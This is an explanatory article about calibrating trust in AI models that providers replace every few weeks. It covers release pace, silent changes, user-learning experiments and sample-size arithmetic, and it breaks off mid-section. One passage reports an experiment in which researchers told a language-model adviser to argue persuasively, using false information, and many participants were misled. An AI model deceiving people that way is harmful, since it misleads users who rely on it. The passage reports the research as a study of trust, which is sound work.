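# Calibrating trust in AI models that are replaced every few weeks

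## Trust, calibration and the pace at which models are replaced

Calibrating trust in an AI model means matching one's confidence in it to how often it is right. With most tools, people do this by trying the tool, finding out where it fails and adjusting. This works if the tool stays the same for long enough, but the large language models that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell often do not. Their developers now release successors within weeks or months, and sometimes change a model while people are using it, so a user's experience may be out of date before they have enough to judge the model by.

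Suppose an accountant starts using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on its release day, 24 July 2026. Over two months, the accountant gives it different kinds of work and checks the results. It drafts client letters well, and its contract summaries need only a glance, but it gets depreciation schedules wrong so often that the accountant goes back to doing them by hand. This division of labour has settled by 22 September, when Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5. If the accountant's software switches to the new model, all of that checking was done on the old one. The new model may be able to do depreciation schedules, in which case the accountant is wasting hours on them. It may also be worse at contract summaries, so that a glance is no longer enough.

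Developers describe much the same thing. In *What Goes Around Comes Around*, a post on a programmers' site, one developer recalls settling on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 for hard problems and Claude 4.6 for readable prose, then deciding after two weeks with the next Claude that the two companies' models had swapped characteristics. This is only one person's impression. *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that when programmers switched an application tuned for Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, some requests failed outright because the new model rejects the old way of turning off its extended reasoning.

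### Trust, reliance and warrant

Reliance means acting on a model's output without doing the work oneself or fully checking it. Trust is the attitude behind it. John Lee and Katrina See's *Trust in Automation* (2004), a review of how people work with automated systems, distinguishes the two because trust guides reliance but doesn't determine it. Whether to rely on an answer also depends on the cost of an error and the cost of a check. Let p be the chance that an answer is right, L the loss from acting on a wrong one, and c the cost of a check that catches every error. Skipping the check saves money on average when (1 − p) × L is smaller than c. Suppose the accountant trusts the model equally with letters and tax filings because it is right 98 times in 100 on both, and a check costs £20. A mistake in a letter costs £100, so the expected loss is £2 and the letter can go out unchecked. A mistake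 in a tax filing costs £5,000, so the expected loss is £100 and the filing needs a check.

Calibrated trust matches how often the model is right on the kind of task at hand. Lee and See define calibration more generally as the fit between a person's trust and a system's actual capabilities. When the fit is poor, people may rely on a system beyond its abilities or leave a good one unused. They also define two finer measures, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how sharply a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular part or function of the system, or to its performance at a particular time. If a model is right on 98% of letters and 62% of depreciation schedules, a user who does equal numbers of each and expects 80% from both is right about the average, but underestimates the model on letters and overestimates it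 on schedules by 18 percentage points each.

Model replacement is mainly a problem for specificity in time, which is how closely trust follows changes in the system. A user who trusts "Claude" or "ChatGPT" in general has attached that trust to a name, which stays the same when the model behind it changes.

Trust in a model can also be accurate by luck. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and colleagues, 2021) calls trust warranted when the model's trustworthiness causes it. Warranted trust therefore rests on evidence that would have been different if the model were unreliable. Suppose two colleagues both believe, correctly, that a model gets 95 in 100 contract summaries right. One compared 100 summaries with the contracts and found five errors, while the other trusts the model because its summaries are well written. If the model is secretly replaced with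 one that gets 70 in 100 right, the first colleague, who is still checking, will find about 30 errors in the next hundred and reconsider. The second will keep trusting it, because a worse model can write just as fluently.

In the same way, a change of model can leave trust calibrated but no longer warranted. If Opus 5.5 happens to be exactly as good at contracts as Opus 5 was, the accountant's old trust is still calibrated. But the checks behind it would have come out the same even if Opus 5.5 had been terrible. For the trust to be warranted again, the accountant needs fresh checks or some reason to think the old results carry over.

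Users can gather this kind of evidence themselves or rely on someone else's. Trust earned by observation comes from checked answers, meaning outputs whose correctness the user later finds out. These answers concern exactly the jobs the user cares about, but they accumulate slowly. Trust borrowed from others' tests is available the day a model comes out and often rests on thousands of questions, but someone else chose the questions, and the user has to trust the tester as well. Jacovi and colleagues classify both as extrinsic trust, which comes from how a model performs under evaluation rather than from confidence in the way it reasons.

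Test results borrowed from others also go out of date, though in a different way. Models now reach the top scores within months on tests built to stay difficult for years, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI). Once every leading model scores near the top of a test, the test no longer shows which is better. When ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that people solve easily, opened in March 2026, the best model scored 0.37%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on 3 September, according to 新智元.

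### How a model can change under its user

The most obvious change is a new version, which is a fixed set of model weights released under its own name or date. Weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds. Developers announce new versions, so users know that something has changed, but they may not know how much. A version can also come with new default settings. For example, 新智元 notes that a programmer who leaves the "effort" setting blank got high effort from Opus 5 but gets medium effort from Opus 5.5. Anyone who compares the two models on their default settings without noticing this is comparing them at different effort levels.

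Users can be switched to a new model version without doing anything. Programmers request a model by an identifier. Some identifiers are meant to always refer to the same version, called a snapshot. Others, called aliases, are names that the provider can point to a newer version at any time. OpenAI's alias "gpt-4o", for example, referred to a snapshot dated 13 May 2024 until OpenAI redirected it that October to one dated 6 August. Requesting a snapshot instead of an alias is called pinning, and it works only until the provider withdraws the snapshot. Users of chat applications usually have no identifier to pin. *Why Enterprises Are Quietly Building Multi-Model AI Stacks*, a critical account by the customer-service software company Kapture, describes how OpenAI removed GPT-5.2 from ChatGPT and moved conversations still running on it to a successor.

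A model's answers can also get better or worse without any change to its weights, because the provider has changed the serving layer. This layer is everything between the weights and the user, such as the hidden instructions a provider places before each conversation, the default settings, and the hardware. What surrounds a model can make a large difference. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard set-up and 99.9% with a particular software framework around it. Providers do not always announce changes to the serving layer, and a change in behaviour that users are not told about is called a silent change.

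Routing sends different requests to different models. ChatGPT has done this since August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 with a component that decides whether a question goes to a fast model or a slower one that reasons at length. Businesses also do it to save money. Vercel, a web-hosting company, runs a gateway that passes developers' requests to models from many laboratories. In its *AI Gateway Production Index*, which draws on more than 200,000 teams, high-volume workloads use over 30 different models on average. A user of such a system can check a hundred answers and still have seen only three or four from any one model.

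Finally, some systems learn during use, by storing notes about the user or updating their own weights. The owner is supposed to learn about the tool by using it, but the tool changes partly because of that use.

### How fast models turn over

People discussing the pace of AI tend to conflate three intervals: how often developers release models, how long users stay with one, and how long a version remains available.

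新智元 counted eight flagship models from Anthropic and six from OpenAI between 1 January and 22 September 2026, an average of one every 19 days. Anthropic's average interval fell from 46 days in the first half of the year to 26 days after that. "Flagship" has no agreed meaning, so the count is approximate. OpenAI's six can be reconstructed from Kapture's list, which has GPT-5.3 in February, GPT-5.4 in March and GPT-5.5 in April, and the September releases of GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Sol and Luna came out on the same day, but counting them as one launch only changes the overall average to one every 20 days.

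The interval between releases depends far more on whose releases one counts. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), from a marketplace that gives developers access to models from dozens of laboratories, reports about 1.8 new models a day. *Model Release Exhaustion*, by the investor Tunguz, counts about 20 a month from the major laboratories. Adding the 28 flagships that 新智元 attributes to ten Chinese developers shortens the interval between flagships to about six days. The accountant uses one line of models from one company. Opus 4.8 came out on 28 May, Opus 5 on 24 July and Opus 5.5 on 22 September, with gaps of 57 and 60 days. Anyone who uses only one line waits about that long for a new model, roughly three times the 19 days in the headline.

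Not every release is a reason to switch models. Tunguz finds that big gains on the intelligence index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, come about once a quarter, with smaller steps between. About 84% of the tokens (the word fragments that models read and write, and that providers bill for) on OpenRouter go to models that are not state of the art, mostly because those are much cheaper. Someone who always wants the best model has to switch more often. In another piece, *The AI Colander*, Tunguz calculates that the average leader holds first place for 41 days.

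How long users stay with a model is harder to determine. *Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, 2026), an article on the technology site TechRadar, reports that models in Vercel's data have a half-life of six weeks and that most traffic runs on models less than two months old. The half-life could be the time in which a model loses half its traffic, or the median age of the models that carry the traffic. These are equal if every model starts with the same volume and then loses users at a constant rate. Models under 60 days old would then carry 1 − 2^(−60/42), or about 63%, of traffic, which agrees with "most". Real adoption is less regular. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) describes GLM 5.2, a cheap model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights anyone may download. Its daily volume grew about fiftyfold between 16 June and the end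 of the month, and in barely two weeks it accounted for 76% of its model family's June traffic.

On either reading, the six-week figure comes from a vendor and describes developers' traffic. Vercel sells the gateway, and its customers can often change models by editing one line of code. Its volume figures count tokens, and agents (programs that call a model repeatedly to finish a task) accounted for 59% of them in its first index. A few large automated systems changing supplier can therefore affect the figures more than thousands of people who keep their old habits. The churn is still real. Among teams that ran more than ten million tokens in both June and July 2026, three in four changed at least a tenth of their mix of models, and three in five changed at least a quarter, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls*. But those teams were often moving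 work to cheaper models, which were not necessarily newer.

Turnover looks somewhat slower when measured by customers instead of tokens. According to Tunguz, models keep anywhere from a high single-digit percentage to about 40% of their customers, with the most loyal groups near the top of that range in their fifth month. If the whole range applies to month five and customers leave at a steady rate, the half-life is about six weeks at the bottom of the range (say 8%) and about sixteen weeks at the top. Six weeks therefore looks like the fast end, and a careful user who wants to learn how a model behaves could plausibly stay two or three times as long.

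SoftwareSeni's *The Model Release Treadmill*, a software company's blog post, says that models' working lives are shrinking from 12 to 18 months towards six. Individual models fit both ends of that range. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 in May 2025 and scheduled their retirement for 15 June 2026, almost 13 months later, with about 62 days' notice. OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 in March 2026, about four months after releasing it. It released GPT-5.5 on 23 April and scheduled its removal from ChatGPT and from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, for 14 October, 174 days later. But a company can remove a model from its chat application while programmers still have access to it, so part of the apparent shrinking may come from comparing different products.

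GPT-6 Astra was released 133 days after GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.5 was scheduled for removal 41 days after that. Someone who had spent the summer checking GPT-5.5's answers could keep using those results for those 41 days if they stayed on GPT-5.5. Experience with a model stops applying directly when the user switches to another model or the provider removes the old one, not when a new one is released. In a chat application, the provider may decide both the switch and the removal.

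Occasionally a government forces a model out of use. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and within four days Vercel's customers were sending it 22 requests for every 100 they sent to Opus 4.8. A US export-control directive took effect on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended access to comply. The model did not return until 1 July, so early users could not apply what they had learned about it for the rest of June.

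Frequent releases affect even buyers who keep their current model, because they have to decide each time whether to switch. In the first week of September 2026, Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI all released or updated models. CNBC's report on that week, retold in IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026), describes chief executives and IT managers spending a great deal of time and money comparing prices and abilities to avoid falling behind. Zhen Lu, head of the AI start-up Runpod, told CNBC that "model fatigue" had become a real problem. Lu was excited by the innovation but thought companies were under pressure to keep attracting attention. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that everyone was speeding up and attributed part of that week's rush to people returning from their summer holidays.

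Lu's company sells computing power to AI developers, so Lu is hardly an ordinary buyer. A survey of business customers that Fortune (2026) reported in March comes closer to the ordinary buyer's view. A third of the customers said their main obstacle was a lack of capacity to research and test new tools, and some said they had no bandwidth to try every option. Buyers in that position have to base most of their trust in a new version on other people's judgment.

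## What people learn about a model's reliability from using it

Buyers who cannot test every new release may still learn how reliable a model is by using it. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study of how people deal with false but plausible output, describes this learning as a loop in which a user approaches a model with a goal and some expectations, sees the output, adjusts the expectations and tries again, getting better over many rounds at judging when to rely on it. The loop works only if the user finds out whether the output was right, and several experiments from 2026 show how much depends on this. These experiments test the easiest case, because the model is not replaced while a participant is using it.

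### Advisers that were always right or always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which people discussed questions with an AI adviser. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and said how confident they were in each answer. The questions were hard, and participants got only about half right. They then discussed five of the questions with the adviser by text message, for up to five minutes each, and could change each answer afterwards.

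The researchers had instructed the adviser, a language model, to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could, using false information if necessary. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer. The rate at which participants gave in during the fifth conversation therefore measured how much the first four had affected their reliance on the adviser.

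The table gives the share of participants who adopted the AI adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment | Participant's view of the fifth question | Feedback after each conversation | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | Unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Confident and correct | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
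| 3 | Confident and correct | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4 | Confident, right or wrong | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |

In Experiment 1, the 123 participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, and they followed a good adviser more than a bad one. Even so, 61% of people followed the adviser that had never been right. That is well above the roughly 40% who would have switched by chance because they were so unsure of their own answers to the fifth question. In Experiment 2, the 128 participants never saw the correct answers, and an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had been right four times in a row.

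The first two experiments took place at different times, so the groups might have differed in some way other than feedback. Experiment 3 avoided this problem by assigning 420 people to the conditions at random. It was also a harder test of the adviser's influence, because the fifth question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). With feedback, 67% of people followed the adviser with the perfect record and 21% followed the one that had never been right. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

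The 67% is not very reassuring, because the adviser was arguing for a wrong answer. It talked two-thirds of the people who had seen it be right four times out of something they knew. Following a source with a perfect record is reasonable, but relying on that record led people to a wrong answer as soon as the adviser's behaviour changed. The same could happen to a user whose provider had swapped in a worse model.

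Experiment 4 compared AI advisers with human ones, who were other participants following the same instructions. Everyone received feedback. Across all five conversations, people ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the humans 65% of the time. The gap was there in the first conversation, before either kind of adviser had a record. When the adviser disagreed with them, 83% of people adopted the AI's answer and 50% adopted the human's. (The researchers had to change models for this experiment, because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, which they used for the others.)

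Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in AI advisers and then lose trust rather than gain it. This fits the experiments in which most people followed the adviser from the start, since their trust had little room to rise. It fits Experiment 3 less well, because people who got feedback confirming their adviser's perfect record followed it 29 percentage points more often than people whose adviser had the same record but who got no feedback. Feedback can apparently build trust as well as reduce it when people have a strong opinion of their own.

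The experiments have limits. Participants had five short conversations in one sitting and earned nothing for correct answers, and the misleading adviser had been told to mislead them, whereas ordinary models mostly make mistakes by accident. But advisers that are right 100% and 0% of the time should be the easiest to tell apart. If people cannot do this without feedback, they are unlikely to distinguish a model that is right 95% of the time from one that is right 85% of the time.

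### Why use without feedback teaches so little

Without feedback, a user can still compare a model's answers with their own. How much they learn from this depends on how often they are right themselves. Suppose a user answers a share u of two-option questions correctly, a model answers a share a correctly, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability u × a + (1 − u) × (1 − a). A user who is right 90% of the time will agree with a perfect model on 90% of questions and with an always-wrong one on 10%, so they will soon notice the difference. A user who is right half the time will agree with either model on half the questions, so they can't tell the two apart by agreement alone, however many conversations they have.

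Jones and colleagues put their participants in the second situation. Each participant had got two of the first four questions right and two wrong, and every adviser agreed with them twice. These conditions are harsher than much of ordinary life, where people know something about what they ask. But people mostly consult a model about things they don't already know, so they are often closer to the second user than the first.

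Users can't reliably judge a model by whether it contradicts something they are sure of. On these questions, 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

Participants did resist some falsehoods. During the first four conversations in Experiment 3, people without feedback adopted true answers 81% of the time and false ones 48% of the time. But in the fifth conversation, those with the always-wrong adviser still followed that adviser as readily as those with the always-right adviser followed theirs. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. In Experiment 2, people without feedback reported that the always-right adviser had made fewer mistakes than the others, but this made no difference to whose answers they adopted.

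People who rated themselves more expert in physics, logic or probability were more accurate to begin with, but no harder to persuade. An adviser that flattered the participant in its first message was more likely to persuade them, and none of the other tactics the researchers examined predicted success at that stage. The researchers did not deliberately vary flattery, so it may not have been the cause.

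Spending more time with a model seems to do little on its own to correct people's trust in it. In Experiment 2, people's willingness to follow the adviser showed no trend across conversations. People might still learn slowly over hundreds of conversations, but nobody in these experiments had that many. Someone who uses a model every day will sometimes find out by accident whether an answer was right, and may gradually learn from these discoveries. If so, they learn mainly from the few answers they can check and little from the rest of their use.

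### Learning fast from instant feedback

People can learn how reliable a model is quickly when they find out after every answer whether it was right. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) gave 200 people 50 rounds of a simple task, which took about nine minutes. In each round, participants watched coloured dots move for one second. An AI then named the colour with the most dots and gave its confidence as a percentage, and participants judged whether it was right. They learned immediately whether their judgment was correct, and earned a cent if it was.

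In fact there were equal numbers of dots of each colour, so watching them was no help. The AI was right half the time, so always trusting it would have been no better than guessing. The only way to do well was to learn what the AI's confidence meant. The researchers assigned each participant to one of four versions of the AI:

| AI's confidence | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | Participants' accuracy, first 10 rounds | Last 10 rounds |
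|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

Someone who knew the pattern perfectly could have reached 97%. In the standard, overconfident and underconfident versions, people got most of the way to that score in 50 rounds. Users can therefore learn to discount the confidence an AI reports when it exaggerates.

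Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a simple rule. Let c be the confidence that the AI reports and v the chance that the participant gives it of being right. The rule connects them through log-odds, which are the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Here b is baseline trust, which makes the participant more or less trusting whatever confidence the AI reports, and w is sensitivity to that confidence. If w is zero, the participant ignores the AI's confidence, and if w is negative, the participant takes high confidence as a bad sign. After each round, the participant compares v with the outcome, g, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The prediction error is g − v. Baseline trust changes by a learning rate times this error, and sensitivity changes by its own learning rate times the error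 times the log-odds of c.

At the start of the experiment, the average participant had b of about 0.6 and w of about 0.69. When the AI reported 80% confidence, the rule gives v, the participant's estimate of the chance that the AI is right, of about 83%. If both learning rates are 0.1, a round number chosen for illustration, a wrong answer lowers b to about 0.52 and w to about 0.58, and the next time the AI reports 80%, the participant's estimate is 79%. A correct answer would instead raise the estimate by less than one point, because the participant expected it and the rule makes smaller changes when the outcome is less surprising.

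Without the feedback g, the rule produces no prediction error, so b and w cannot change, however many answers the participant sees. Something close to this happened in Jones and colleagues' experiments without feedback.

The reversed version, in which the AI was more likely to be wrong when it was confident, was much harder. Li and Steyvers counted people as non-learners if their accuracy over the last 20 rounds was 60% or less. In the reversed version 44% were non-learners, compared with fewer than 15% in the other versions. Those who learned ended with w at about −2.15, which means they treated the AI's confidence as a sign that it was probably wrong. The non-learners ended with w close to zero. They had stopped believing the AI's confidence but had not learned to use it in reverse.

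According to the fitted rule, learners adjusted their sensitivity about 30 times faster than non-learners after the AI made an error. Because the researchers had sorted people by how much they learned, this describes the difference between the groups more than it explains it. The result still matters for anyone using a model whose most confident answers are its least accurate, because experience may teach them to ignore its confident tone without teaching them to distrust that tone.

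These participants learned under unusually good conditions. The AI's confidence was almost enough to tell them whether it was right, they got feedback within seconds of every judgment, and they had no arguments to evaluate. A chat assistant usually offers an explanation instead of a confidence score, and a wrong answer can come with a persuasive explanation, as happened in the experiments by Jones and colleagues.

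### Updating by half, or not at all

People can revise their beliefs about a model's reliability in the right direction but too slowly. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, measured how quickly people learn, using 240 participants and 7,200 trials. Each participant worked with what appeared to be one AI assistant to spot grammatical errors, plan a day's travel and answer questions about pictures. The researchers had scripted its answers to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures.

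Each task had ten trials. In each trial, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated, from 0 to 100, how likely the AI was to be right next time.

The researchers used Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in light of evidence, to judge whether people changed their estimates enough. Under this rule, the more firmly someone holds a belief, the less new evidence should change it. So before each task, the researchers asked participants what they would believe if the AI's next answer was right and what they would believe if it was wrong. They used these responses to treat each person's initial belief as if it rested on a certain number of earlier AI answers.

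On average, people adjusted their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule implied (a ratio of 0.52). If the rule called for lowering an estimate from 70 to 60, people would typically lower it to 65. The benchmark came from participants' own predictions of how they would react, so they adjusted less than their own predictions implied. Their estimates also affected how often they let the AI answer. People who thought the AI more accurate did so more often, while people who were confident in their own ability did so less.

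*The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), a reanalysis of the data by the same researchers, published in August, found that 67.3% of the estimates did not change at all after feedback. Among those that did change, the ratio of the change to the one Bayes' rule prescribes was 0.949. This suggests that the average of about half comes from mixing many unchanged estimates with a smaller number that moved by roughly the right amount, rather than from everyone taking half-steps. People were more likely to change their estimate when the outcome surprised them.

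Biswas and colleagues caution that people may have learned something even from the two-thirds of feedback that didn't change their ratings. A participant might have become slightly less confident in the AI without bothering to move a slider from 70 to 68, or might think only in round numbers. Some may have grown tired of answering the same question 30 times. The 0.949 figure leaves out every case in which people did not move the slider, so it can't show that they are nearly perfect learners.

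One comparison suggests that at least some of the failure to update was real. Some participants never changed their estimate of the AI's accuracy within any of the three tasks, even though its results surprised them as much as everyone else and they were not already well calibrated. Their estimates were off by an average of 29.5 percentage points at both the start and the end of a task. People who changed their estimate at least once improved from an average error of 30.5 points, but were still off by 21.1 points after ten checked answers with immediate feedback.

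### One reputation for every task

An ideal user would keep a separate estimate of the AI's reliability for each kind of work. The first experiment by Biswas and colleagues shows that people only partly do this. Participants who rated the AI 10 points higher at the end of one task rated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. The lower figure adjusts for some people giving generous ratings throughout. Suppose one person finishes the grammar task thinking the AI is right 40% of the time, and another finishes the picture task thinking it is right 80% of the time. Using the lower figure, the second person would start travel planning with an estimate about 12 points higher, although neither has seen the AI plan a trip.

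Biswas and colleagues treat this carry-over as irrational, because an ideal reasoner would start afresh on an unrelated task. That seems too strict. The participants were using what looked like one system, and a system that is good at one thing is often good at others. They couldn't have known in advance that the researchers had set the accuracy of each task separately, so that success at grammar did not predict success at travel. The carry-over is a problem when a user doesn't correct it with evidence from the new task, which is likely given the slow updating.

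Bad impressions also carry over and can last. In an early experiment on this, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues asked people to judge 60 answers from a simulated question-answering system and bet up to 10 cents on each judgment (*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, 2023). The questions had invented premises, so participants couldn't look up the answers and had to rely on the system's stated confidence. For one group, that confidence was a fairly good guide to whether the answers were right throughout. Another group saw ten such answers, then five that were wrong but highly confident, and then 45 more like the first ten.

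Those five answers affected the second group for the rest of the session. They bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 in the first group, and judged 78% of the answers correctly, compared with 89%. In a further experiment that varied the number of confident errors, people who had seen five recovered much of their accuracy but still bet less. In the last 20 questions they were right 90% of the time, compared with 92% for people who had seen none, and bet 5.3 cents, compared with 6.8.

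The distrust also spread from mathematics to trivia and from trivia to mathematics. When all the confident errors were in one subject, people bet less on the other as well. Bets fell further in the subject with the errors, to an average of 5.0 cents compared with 5.4 in the other, so people distinguished somewhat between the two.

Trust that applies to a whole system in this way has what Lee and See call low specificity. The accountant who catches Opus 5 making mistakes in depreciation schedules may start to doubt its contract summaries, which are fine. More dangerously, its good letters may make its tax work seem more reliable than it is. Keeping a separate tally of right and wrong answers for each kind of work would help with this. It would also help people who are slow to revise their trust, because the tally changes with every result.

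### Quick, late and missing feedback

How much users can learn from ordinary work depends on whether, and how soon, they find out if the model was right. Code is the standard example of quick feedback, since users can see within seconds that a program doesn't run. Biswas and colleagues also list grammar, mathematics, data cleaning, form-filling and answers with citations that the user can follow. Users still need to be able to recognise a correct result, so someone who asks a model to correct their grammar because their own is poor will learn little about the model's reliability from reading the corrections. Code that runs may also give wrong results, or contain a security flaw that nobody notices for a year.

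Data from programmers fit the idea that quick feedback lets people adjust their reliance on a model. Anthropic studied how people use Claude Code, its programming agent, which can ask for approval before each action or proceed without it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let it proceed without approval in about 20% of sessions, and that more experienced users do so more often. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupt it more often when something seems unusual. Users seem to be learning where to direct their attention, but Anthropic was improving the product over the same period and experienced users were setting it more ambitious tasks, so it's unclear how much of the change came from learning.

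Users find out late whether a model's forecasts, investment advice or diet plans were good. If a model predicts in January what interest rates will be in July, the user must wait six months to learn whether it was right. At the pace of the Opus releases in 2026, Anthropic would have brought out about three newer models by then. A single result is also weak evidence of reliability. If a model gives an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, the model may still have been right about the odds, because events with a 70% chance fail to happen 30% of the time. Jones and colleagues point out that some outcomes are hard to interpret even once they are known. A person who doesn't get a job after a model helped with the application letter can't easily tell whether the letter was to blame.

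Feedback can also be one-sided. An error in a tax filing that nobody queries looks just like a correct filing. Suppose a model makes mistakes in 10 filings out of 100 and the tax office queries only three of them. An accountant who counts the queries will conclude that the model is right 97% of the time, when the true figure is 90%. More use won't correct this estimate, because the same share of errors will go unnoticed.

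Some questions never get a settled answer, such as how best to handle a quarrel with a friend or how to interpret a disputed historical event, so users can't learn from them whether the model was right. In other cases, users could check the answer but don't. They may be especially unlikely to check when the output looks finished. In Anthropic's *AI fluency index*, users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts in conversations where Claude produced something like a document or a program, and 3.1 points less likely to ask it to explain its reasoning. These differences are small, and the conversations wouldn't show whether users checked the output elsewhere.

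For work of this last kind, the user can create the missing feedback. The accountant can check a contract summary in a few minutes by comparing it with the contract. To avoid the one-sided evidence that complaints provide, the accountant should randomly select the summaries to check, including some that look good.

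## How many checked answers experience needs, and how fast they lose value

How many summaries the accountant needs to check depends on how common errors are and how long the model stays in use. The sample sizes below come from standard statistical formulas, not experiments. They assume a user who gives every result its proper weight, which most of the participants studied by Biswas and colleagues did not do. They also assume that checking catches every error, that the checked answers resemble future work, and that the model is equally likely to be right each time, regardless of its earlier answers.

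The assumption that checks are independent often fails. If one client's contracts are all badly scanned, the model may get several of them wrong for that reason. Suppose the accountant checks 30 summaries in six batches of five, and results within a batch have a correlation of 0.3. Those checks give as much information as about 14 independent ones (30 / (1 + 4 × 0.3)). *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows how assessors in software testing can include their doubts about independence in the calculation. A simpler remedy for the accountant is to spread the checks over many clients and weeks.

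### Combining a first guess with checked answers

Most users have some expectation of a new model before they check anything. The Beta-binomial rule combines this expectation with the results of their checks. Let p₀ be the accuracy a user expects at first, and S the number of checked answers that this expectation is worth. After n checks, of which r were right, the estimate is

(S × p₀ + r) / (S + n)

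Biswas and colleagues used this rule as their benchmark and call S "stickiness". Users can work out their own S the way the researchers did, by asking what accuracy they would expect after one more right answer. Someone who expects 80% accuracy now and would expect 82% after another right answer has an S of 9, since (9 × 0.8 + 1) / 10 is 0.82. Where participants' answers to this question were unusable, the researchers mostly set S to 10.

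Suppose the accountant expects 80% accuracy on contract summaries, with an S of 10, and checks five a week. After six weeks, 27 of the 30 are right, so the estimate is (8 + 27) / 40, or 87.5%. With an S of 100, the estimate would be only about 82%.

After 27 right answers out of 30, the estimate is still uncertain. Ignoring the initial expectation, the 95% Wilson interval (a standard range that contains the true accuracy about 95% of the time) runs from about 74% to 97%. If a check costs £20 and a mistake in a summary costs £200, skipping the check saves money when the error rate is below 10%. The interval corresponds to error rates from 3% to 26%, so six weeks of checking are not enough to tell whether skipping the check would save money.

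Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many checks. With 108 right out of 120, the interval runs from 83% to 94%. At five checks a week, 120 checks take 24 weeks, nearly three times as long as the gap between recent Opus releases.

Splitting the checks between different kinds of work leaves less evidence about each. If the accountant's 30 checks cover ten letters, ten summaries and ten depreciation schedules, and nine of the ten summaries are right, the interval for summaries runs from 60% to 98%. Results from one kind of work can help set the starting expectation for another, but S should be small unless the two are closely related.

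### Rare errors need far more checks

A serious error can matter even if it happens only once in a hundred answers. If a model makes such errors 1% of the time, the chance of seeing none in n checks is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at 299 checks. The accountant therefore needs about 300 checks without a serious error to rule out a rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence. If one check finds a serious error, the number rises to about 470. At five checks a week, 300 checks would take 60 weeks. In that time, Anthropic would release about seven new versions of Opus at its 2026 pace.

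Some jobs need far fewer checks than this, and others need more. In the earlier accountant example, a check costs £20, a mistake in a letter costs £100 and a mistake in a tax filing costs £5,000. Skipping the check therefore saves money if fewer than 20% of letters or 0.4% of tax filings are wrong. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below that threshold, the accountant would have to check 14 letters, or about 750 tax filings, and find no mistakes.

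Comparing two versions is harder still. Suppose the user wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between accuracies p₁ and p₂, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The number of checks needed on each version is roughly

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Distinguishing 80% accuracy from 90% takes about 200 checked answers per version, while distinguishing 98% from 99% takes about 2,300, even though the better version makes half as many errors in both cases. At five checks a week, 2,300 would take almost nine years.

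Better models are harder to get to know through use, because users learn how a model fails mainly by seeing it fail. A model that is wrong 20% of the time makes about ten errors in 50 checks, but one that is wrong 1% of the time takes about 1,000 checks to make as many. The same number of checks does give a narrower interval, in percentage points, when accuracy is near 99% than when it is near 80%. But users will want to give the more accurate model work in which mistakes are more serious, and there the difference between a 1% and a 2% error rate may decide whether they can rely on it.

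### What old checks are worth on a new version

When the accountant moves from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, the old results still count as some evidence about the new model, but each counts for less than a fresh check because two sources of uncertainty add together.

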